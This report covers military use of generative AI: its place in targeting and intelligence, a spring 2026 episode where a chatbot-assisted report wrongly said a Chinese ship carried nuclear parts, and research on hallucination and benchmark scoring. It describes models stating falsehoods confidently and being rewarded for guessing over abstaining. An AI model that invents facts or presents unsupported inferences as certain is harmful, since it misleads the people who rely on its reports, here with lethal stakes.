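# Military use of generative AI: hallucination, overtrust and whether the systems are ready for war

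## What armed forces use language models for, and what is in dispute

Military use of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content) mostly involves large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Staff in several armed forces now use these models to draft documents, translate intercepted calls and write intelligence reports. According to *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026), the United States also used them to identify and prioritize targets in its 2026 war with Iran. The models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and the people who review their output may trust it too much. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about whether such systems should be used in war now, and in which parts of it.

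### How a language model reaches a military user

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The program calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, teaches it to answer questions, summarise and draft. Unless its makers attach a search engine or a database, no step in this process checks the output against a record of the facts, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in the material it was given.

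The simplest way for a soldier to use a language model is through a general chatbot, like those on GenAI.mil, the platform the Pentagon opened to its staff in December 2025. The user types a question or pastes in a document, and the model generates a response.

A second arrangement connects the model to an archive, which may hold classified files. Software searches the archive for relevant passages, then gives them to the model with the question. This makes the model less likely to invent facts, but the search can miss a crucial report, and the model can misstate the reports it receives. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement with seven AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*.

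A language model can also be one part of a larger system, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine sensor and intelligence data and to manage targeting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Palantir advertises another product, MetaConstellation, as a system in which image recognition picks out vehicles and buildings, other programs process text and signals, and the user asks questions in plain English. Such a system's answer can be wrong even when the language model works correctly, because the model may be restating an image recogniser's mistake in fluent prose.

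### From the memo to the target list

Routine writing is the easiest use to defend. For a NATO symposium paper, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot what armed forces could do with it, then judged the answers themselves. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. Its list of suggestions changed when they repeated the conversation on another day, for no reason they could find. Its proposals also became more modest under further questioning. In logistics, it ended up recommending language models for text analysis, question answering and paperwork, but no longer for running the supply chain. Copilot was running on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since overtaken, so the ranking of tasks is more useful than the particular failures.

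A mistake in a memo usually wastes time and perhaps causes some embarrassment, and a reader who has the original can find it. But a wrong figure in a summary of a maintenance manual could cause an aircraft to crash.

Readers of intelligence reports are further from the original. Wood and colleagues describe a product from the company Primer that, according to its marketing, filters music and other noise out of intercepted Russian audio, translates the speech into English and condenses it into bullet points. If it misinterprets a local expression, it can present a harmless remark as a threat, and an analyst who doesn't know Russian can't easily tell. Errors can also spread when reports are passed on. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in spring 2026 a false report written with the help of AI, about a Chinese ship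 and a nuclear weapons programme, led US forces to start planning a response.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) argues that AI tools would help with two parts of operational planning other than choosing targets: keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition, and shortening the 72 hours that American staffs need to plan a day's air sorties. These tools do not exist yet, and the main obstacle it identifies is that the data sit in slides and home-made spreadsheets in individual units. Errors in supply planning can be serious, since a battery without shells cannot fire, but many are discovered when a delivery does not arrive. Errors in forecasts of what the enemy will do are harder to catch. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warned in April 2025 that such forecasts involve uncertainty that no system can remove, and that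 language models may present wrong answers confidently and make up justifications for them.

Target nomination, at the far end of these uses, is the proposal of a person, object or place for attack, before legal and command review. Wood and colleagues point out that a tool for intelligence analysis and a tool for nominating targets can make the same mistake. The difference is what the output is for. They add that a nominating tool lets people hand over the judgement of who might live or die, which an analytical tool does not necessarily do. This distinction is sound but limited, because a summary that an analyst requested as background can turn up a week later in the file that supports a strike.

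### The targeting cycle, step by step

Military doctrines divide the targeting cycle in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing it. They think AI support for setting goals is still mostly an aspiration. The other three phases can be split into six steps, which in practice overlap and loop back to earlier ones.

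1. Find. Analysts notice something of possible military interest in images, signals or reports. Image recognition does much of this work. A language model comes in where the raw material is words, for instance to translate and condense intercepted conversations.
2. Identify. Analysts establish what the object is, or who the person is. A model can pull together scattered files and answer questions about them. If it supplies a false link here, every later step inherits it.
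3. Nominate. Staff propose the target and rank it against others. A model can help draw up the list, suggest an order or write the supporting case.
4. Review. Lawyers and commanders check the identification, the legality of the attack and the likely harm to civilians, and staff choose a weapon. A model can summarise the file for them. Blanchard and Bruun also mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. A reviewer who reads only a summary by the model that helped to write the nomination is not making an independent check.
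5. Strike. A person gives the order, and a crew or a weapon carries it out. Software can format the order and send it to the right unit. The language model has little to do at this point, since guidance in missiles and drones mostly relies on other kinds of AI.
6. Assess. Analysts work out what the attack hit and whether to repeat it. A model can draft the damage report. If the draft wrongly lists a target as intact, it invites a second strike.

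Much of the best-known evidence about AI in targeting comes from systems that are not language models, or that nobody has shown to be language models. Wood and colleagues, drawing on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe Israel's Lavender as a system that gives people a risk score based on their phone records, social media contacts and changes of address. Its companion, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Shoker and Dorsey note that the Pentagon has had image recognition in its targeting cycle since 2021, well before language models arrived. Findings about hurried human review of these systems' output may well apply to language models, but the systems' error rates do not.

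### A person formally decides

All the uses in the six steps are decision support, in which software analyses information or recommends an action and a person formally decides. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the two differ in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, someone has to believe the output and act on it before anyone gets hurt. Some equipment can work either way, such as the American Patriot air defence system, which has a manual mode in which an operator decides to fire and an automatic mode in which the system engages by itself.

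US commanders rely heavily on the distinction between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. One commander drew this contrast in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote at the start of their study. He describes an arrangement known as a human in the loop, in which a person must approve an output before it takes effect.

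How much protection human approval gives depends on whether the reviewer would ever say no. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It is one cause of overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its actual reliability on the task warrants. Marketing can be another cause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that approval is always a meaningful safeguard, even with an alert reviewer. She argues that when a model draws on thousands of data points, nobody can check them all to find out whether its conclusion is wrong. Her objection applies most strongly to scores and rankings, and less to a report that rests on three named intercepts, because an analyst with enough time can check all three.

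Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that weapon systems be designed to let commanders exercise judgement over the use of force. According to The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how much time a reviewer must have or which documents they must see. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argue that AI companies set themselves a very low bar when they promise only to stay out of fully autonomous weapons, since the tools they are helping to build today are for decision support.

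### The duties in attack

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a war may fight, places duties on those who plan and order attacks. Distinction requires them to attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

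A model that labels a school as a barracks makes its users more likely to breach the principle of distinction. A summary with no false statements can still distort a proportionality assessment if it leaves out the families on a building's upper floors, and omissions are harder to spot than inventions. Precautions are weaker when targets arrive faster than reviewers can open the files. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

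An honest mistake is not automatically a violation, because the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time. Much therefore depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on this system for this purpose, which is hard to establish if nobody has measured how often it errs. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that their systems can operate within the law. They also argue that technology can raise the standard, because an advanced military may have to take further precautions if its technology makes them feasible. If a language model could reliably find the one old report saying that a compound is now a clinic, a force that had the model would have to justify not using it.

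### Armed forces outside the United States

Most of the public record is American. For other countries it consists largely of procurement notices, leaks and ministers' announcements, which give a better idea of what armed forces want than of what they have.

China's military publishes many of its requests to suppliers. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. That is a small number on a platform that carries around 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters investigation published in the Taipei Times (2025) counted a dozen such tenders, and one that named a model by DeepSeek's rival Alibaba. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios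 in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this claim, which covers only the system's speed and not the quality of its assessments.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick of CSET describe a unit's request for DeepSeek-based translation, question answering, document drafting and flight path analysis, and another request for software to command a group of unmanned vehicles. They warn that such documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what China has adopted. A February 2026 CSET study found requests for decision support in targeting, mostly with small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. It also found that the Chinese military sees these systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. If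 so, it has more reason than most to worry about overtrust, because officers whose own army doubts their judgement may be slow to overrule a machine. Some Chinese researchers are already wary, and Cheung and Lau cite experts who report that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes produced over-aggressive target assignments.

The Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 has built its own language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the unit trained it on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted Palestinian conversations, because commercial models could not handle the spoken dialects. Training was still under way in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed the model. By then, smaller language models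 were already being used to transcribe and translate calls and to pick out people who used words that suggested "troublemaking", and commanders in the West Bank chose suspects for arrest from the growing lists. The army responded only that it uses such tools in a rigorous process meant to ensure accuracy.

The Israeli intelligence sources said the pressing issue in the West Bank was less the models' accuracy than the number of arrests they made possible. Discussions of hallucination tend to overlook this problem, which even an error-free model would not have solved.

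The evidence on other countries is thin. Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data are being used to train targeting models inside Delta, the country's command system, according to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper by the think tank cep. These may not be language models. The same paper describes Russia's military as dependent on foreign models that anyone can download. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to locate US bases, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. NATO has a research group on military uses of language models, and Johansson and Riihonen list hallucination and political bias among the behaviours the group has to watch for in civilian products.

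### What the argument is about

Supporters have a serious case, which begins with how people have performed without these tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both times despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. They also report that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

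That figure measures labour, not accuracy. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the public evidence that AI systems reduce civilian casualties is poor and contested. They add that developers mostly test their models in static conditions, without the time pressure and chain of command that shape how officers use an answer. Without machine assistance, a staff that could not process a thousand targets in a day might attack fewer of them rather than plan all the same strikes by hand.

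Whether generative AI is ready for war depends on the task, the checks in place and the alternative it is compared with. No single answer covers drafting a memo, translating a phone call and drawing up a target list.

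## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran, officials across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces made plans to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen published the story for CNN on 18 September 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

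Almost everything publicly known about the episode comes from that one investigation. Other outlets repeated the story within hours but added no new witnesses or documents, so their articles don't corroborate it. Some also include details that CNN may never have reported, and a few of those details affect how the episode should be interpreted.

### From the manifest to a conclusion

The chain of events began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, which lists its declared cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, and a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* places the analyst inside the Pacific command, but the more careful summaries do not. If the analyst did work there, they could have asked the colleagues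 who supplied the intelligence what it meant.

A manifest is weak evidence. It shows what a shipper declared, often in short technical entries, and many industrial goods, such as valves and high-strength alloys, have both civilian and nuclear uses. Nobody has published the entry or the analyst's prompt. The wording of the prompt matters because a model may answer differently if asked what a material is than if asked whether it could serve a nuclear programme, which is true of a great many metal parts. At this point, a specialist in nuclear procurement could easily have read the entry itself as a check.

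The chatbot then combined open-source intelligence, which anyone can obtain, with secret signals intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Accounts differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes a system that drew on signals intelligence stored in government databases. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the chatbot a mix of classified and open material.

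These versions point to different failures. If the chatbot was connected to a classified archive, its search may have returned an intercept about another ship or missed the one that explained the cargo. If an analyst supplied the documents, the analyst could have checked the answer against them.

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war': US Army nearly boarded a Chinese ship* says the chatbot invented the cargo details. Most outlets used CNN's milder wording, that it "inaccurately identified" the material. It may have made up a fact or drawn a bad inference from a real but ambiguous entry. Both count as hallucination if the source material did not support the conclusion, but they call for different checks. An analyst who asks for the passage behind an invented fact will catch the error, because no such passage exists. A bad inference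 can cite a real manifest and a real intercept, and only someone who reads them and understands the goods will see that they don't support the claim.

### What the second use of AI hid

The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then went to military officials. Ynetnews describes such reports as documents that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Using AI to write up the findings looks harmless on its own, and a rule that allowed AI for drafting but not for analysis would have permitted it.

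The rewriting hid where the claim came from, though nobody has said that it introduced a new error. A chat log shows a question and a machine's answer, and sometimes the documents behind the answer, so anyone who reads it knows that a chatbot made the suggestion. In an official report, the same sentence reads as the judgement of a trained analyst who has weighed the evidence. The reader can no longer tell which parts come from the manifest, which come from an intercept, and which the model generated to connect them.

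Mixing open sources with intercepts made this worse, because a report that rests on both looks as if two independent kinds of evidence agree. Here the chatbot had made the connection between them, so the apparent agreement may have been part of the mistake.

Reformatting can also change how certain a claim sounds. Official reports usually put a clear finding near the top, and a model asked to write in that style may drop a "possibly" from the original answer. If the format has a field for the analyst's confidence, the model can fill it with a plausible phrase even if nobody has made that assessment. The ship report is not public, so it is unknown whether either happened in this case.

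A court case from Chicago shows the same problem. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported on an opinion by Sara Ellis, a federal judge, about immigration agents who used ChatGPT to write their reports on the use of force. Ellis had seen body camera footage in which an agent gave the program a brief description and asked it to compile a narrative. She wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". Ellis could compare the reports with video of the events, whereas the officers who received the ship report apparently had only the finished document until someone asked for more.

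A note attached to the sentence about the cargo could have recorded that a chatbot had inferred what the cargo was, which documents it had used, and whether an analyst had confirmed the inference. This would have been more useful than a general label saying that AI had helped to write the report, because such labels will soon be on most documents and readers will stop noticing them. Keeping the chat log with the report would let a reviewer see the rest of the exchange.

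### The ordinary safeguards

US intelligence agencies already have rules for this kind of problem that predate chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate the underlying information from their own judgements. A companion, Directive 206, requires citations in finished analysis. It is unclear whether the ship report fell under these directives, because public accounts describe it only as a standard intelligence report, and raw field reports follow other rules.

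The directives' requirement to cite sources might not have stopped the report on its own, because the citations could have pointed to a real manifest and real intercepts. The requirement to separate information from judgement would have helped more, because the analyst would have had to write that the documents described a certain material and that the link to a nuclear programme was an inference. A reader might then have asked who made that inference. A statement of confidence is useful only if the analyst has worked it out from the evidence. A model's confident tone is no substitute, because of how developers train models.

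A second analyst or a supervisor who reads the draft before it goes out has the best chance of catching a bad inference, provided they open the sources. TechRadar notes that there is no information on how anyone verified the report before it reached the people preparing the operation. Business Today says the analyst reformatted the findings "without verification". That may be true, but the fuller summaries of CNN's reporting do not say so.

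US intelligence agencies already knew of the risk. In March 2024 the US intelligence community said it needed new tradecraft and training to deal with the dangers of generative AI, including false information (The Washington Times, 2024). Two months later the CIA's chief technologist told Fortune (2024) that such systems were "prone to fabrication". He recommended them for creative work but said he would not yet use them to design an aeroplane.

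Two years later, several officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards, with no shared standards for verifying the output. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, some officials also told CNN that the technology was putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are impressions, and older staff have said the same of younger colleagues about many technologies. But a second reader who is rushed or trusts the tool too much is likely to skim.

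### How close the boarding came

All four of CNN's sources said that the military made plans to intercept the ship. According to Outlook India and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were reportedly in the air. Ynetnews and The Indian Express attribute these details to all four sources, apparently by mistake in condensing the story.

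Even the careful version leaves much unclear. "Preparing to board" could describe a team in a helicopter beside the ship or one checking its equipment on a vessel a day's sailing away. The aircraft could have been carrying troops or watching from a distance. Business Today writes that warplanes scrambled and that high-level commanders authorised the interception. TechRadar's headline describes the cargo as "nuclear arms", while CNN's sources spoke of components. None of the public accounts gives the rank of the officer in charge or how many hours remained. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN also did not say where the ship was going.

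"Almost started a war" is one source's opinion of what a boarding would have led to. It is not absurd, since armed Americans would have been forcing their way onto a Chinese ship during another war. But a similar dispute in 1993 ended without fighting. The United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships shadowed it for weeks. An inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam found none of the chemicals, and China was furious. A boarding in 2026 might have ended the same way, or it might have led to shooting if a sailor had panicked.

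Boarding a foreign ship is serious enough that planners should ask for the evidence and for confirmation from someone who did not write the report. Officials did eventually look at the evidence, and this stopped the operation. The most important missing fact is why they looked. A routine review before the operation may have required it, in which case the last safeguard worked, though very late. But if an officer happened to find the report odd, luck prevented the boarding, and the next false report might not be caught.

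The US government has not supplied the missing details. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. Engadget said in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* that it had also asked the Pentagon for comment. Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026) reported outrage on social media the same day. The published coverage contains no statement from a congressional committee or the Chinese government. Silence about classified operations is normal, so it is not evidence for or against the story.

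### A bad model or a bad procedure

One reading of the episode is that the model failed. The chatbot gave a wrong answer to a question where an error was dangerous, and one of CNN's sources said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. But CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, or even whether it was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil. Engadget lists several companies with Pentagon deals, but some of those deals date from May 2026 and may postdate the incident.

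The distinction between commercial and government tools may matter less than it seems. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The distinction would still matter a great deal for secrecy, because an analyst who pasted intercepts into a chatbot on the open internet would have exposed them. Without the name of the model, nobody can repeat the query on a newer one. A single error also doesn't show how often such errors happen without a count of the reports analysts have written this way.

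The other reading is that the procedure failed and would have failed with any bad source. *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China*, a blog post on The Moderate Voice, takes roughly this view and argues that the more serious issue is how far the claim travelled before anyone questioned it. The Yinhe affair supports this reading, because American intelligence was wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo in that case without using a chatbot. The end of the 2026 episode also supports it. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials established that the chatbot had misidentified the material. If they did so from the documents the analyst had used, then the analyst or a reviewer could have caught the error earlier.

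The procedural reading is the stronger one, but it understates the tool's part in the error. Without AI, combining a manifest with intercepts takes time and often means asking other people, such as a linguist or a weapons specialist, any of whom might have objected to the bad guess. A chatbot lets one person do all of it alone. As one of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." A junior analyst who had made the same guess without AI could also have explained it to a doubtful superior, whereas an analyst who has copied a chatbot's conclusion may not know how the chatbot reached it.

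A more accurate model would produce fewer false reports, but officers would be no better able to recognise them, and might check less often as they came to trust the tool. A rule requiring officers to trace each claim back to its evidence would help catch false claims from both models and human informants. But it would also take up some of the time the tools are supposed to save, which makes it unwelcome in a department whose strategy is to adopt AI quickly.

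An inquiry could settle much of this with the chat log, the report as it circulated and the record of who asked to see the evidence, none of which is public.

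## How often language models invent facts, and why

The public record does not explain why the chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. Researchers have a general account of why language models invent facts, and several groups have measured how often they do. Their tests use questions about civilian subjects such as law, medicine and the contents of Wikipedia.

### Facts that appear only once

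Much of the explanation for why language models invent facts comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

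False statements in the training text cause some errors of this kind. But the paper proves that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. The proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones. A language model can sort the pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement: those above a threshold count as true and the rest as false. Misspelled sentences are easy to sort out, since spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, so a model that has never seen a particular birthday can do no better than chance. The mistakes in sorting set a minimum for the mistakes in writing:

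share of errors in writing ≥ 2 × share of errors in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. A birthday question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero.

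This implies a simpler rule for facts without a pattern. After the first stage of training, a model should get at least as large a share of these facts wrong as the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has recorded only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a species new to her is roughly one in five. Likewise, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it.

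Models rarely misname a capital city but often get details about obscure people wrong. Much of what an intelligence officer wants to know is similarly obscure, such as who commands a particular battalion or what a particular workshop made last year.

Some other errors disappear as models improve. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process text in chunks rather than letters. A later DeepSeek model, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. But reasoning cannot recover a fact, such as a person's birthday, that was never in the training data.

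The proof in the 2023 paper does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, despite the paper's title. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could teach a language model to respond similarly when it doesn't know the answer. They argue that this training often fails to do so because of how developers score their models.

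### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, and guessing still scores better on average when the chance is only 1%. Of the ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit.

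OpenAI's web summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

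Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for mistakes. The examiner chooses a confidence level t and states it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t), which is positive, leaves p − t. Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t.

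With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9.

The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without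 it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though they had been told the penalty, and a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The experiment is good evidence that scoring affects which fixes look worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that public leaderboards help hallucination persist, because no models were trained under the new rules. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

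The arithmetic is useful to armed forces because they can vary t with the task. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. An officer collecting ideas for a memo might accept t = 0.5. For a claim that could send troops aboard a foreign ship, even 0.9 looks low. But a high t only helps if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, and those four models were overconfident.

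### Checking the HalluLens figures

Hallucination rates from *HalluLens*, a benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), have already entered the American military debate. Kane and Chaudhry (August 2026) used them in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks. By their account, the hallucination rates of "frontier models" run from about 27% to 85% on short factual questions and reach 94% on questions about things that don't exist.

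HalluLens has three new tasks and uses fresh questions for each evaluation so that models cannot have memorised them. In the first, a model answers 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The second asks for longer answers, which software then splits into separate claims and checks against Wikipedia. The average share of claims that Wikipedia supported ranged from 38% for a Mistral model to 71% for GPT-4o. The third asks about things that don't exist, including species and medicines whose names the researchers made by mixing up real ones. The correct response is to give no information about them.

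The paper's range of 27% to 85% is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model chose to answer. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest rate, 27%, but it declined 57% of the questions, so it was wrong on about 12% of all questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate, 85%. It declined 14% and was wrong on about 73% of all questions. GPT-4o declined 4% and was wrong on about 43%. Counted over all questions, the 13 models' error rates range from about 8% to 75%, and the lowest belongs to a small Llama model that declined 83% of the questions.

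The 94% figure belongs to Mistral-7B, a small model, on the mixed-up species and medicines. Llama-3.1-405B accepted only 11% of the same invented names.

The term "frontier" overstates how advanced this group was, since ten of the 13 were open models, several of them small. All 13 date from 2024 and newer models have superseded them, so the range is a poor guide to the tools that analysts use in late 2026.

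### Error and abstention rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more current test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each mistake carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries none.

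When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* test in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By spring 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the ranking with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54.

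The table shows how often each model was wrong and how often it gave no full answer, calculated from the published figures as rounded percentages of all questions. It also shows the score each model would get at two different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older question set) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | −54 |
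| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers of any model on the new set, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon does so about one time in nine, but it leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the gap between them grows from 8 points to more than 40. The models were not told about this penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

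In spring 2026, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time but was less likely than its peers to abstain when it lacked the answer.

A low hallucination rate is not by itself a reason to choose a model. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1%, so it must have declined to answer almost everything it did not know. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new set, at 4%. Since its net score is not among the top three, it cannot have answered much more than half the questions correctly.

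All these questions are hard by design, so the 22% rate of wrong answers can't be assumed to hold for everyday questions. The test also measures recall from memory, whereas an analyst will often give the model documents to work from.

### What documents fix and what they leave

With retrieval, a model is connected to an archive and can answer from documents rather than from memory. This removes much of the difficulty with rare facts. It can also supply information from after the model was trained, and a reader can check the answer against the source.

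Web search can halve how often a language model hallucinates and still leave the rate high. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with web search. The questions were difficult, and both models have since been replaced.

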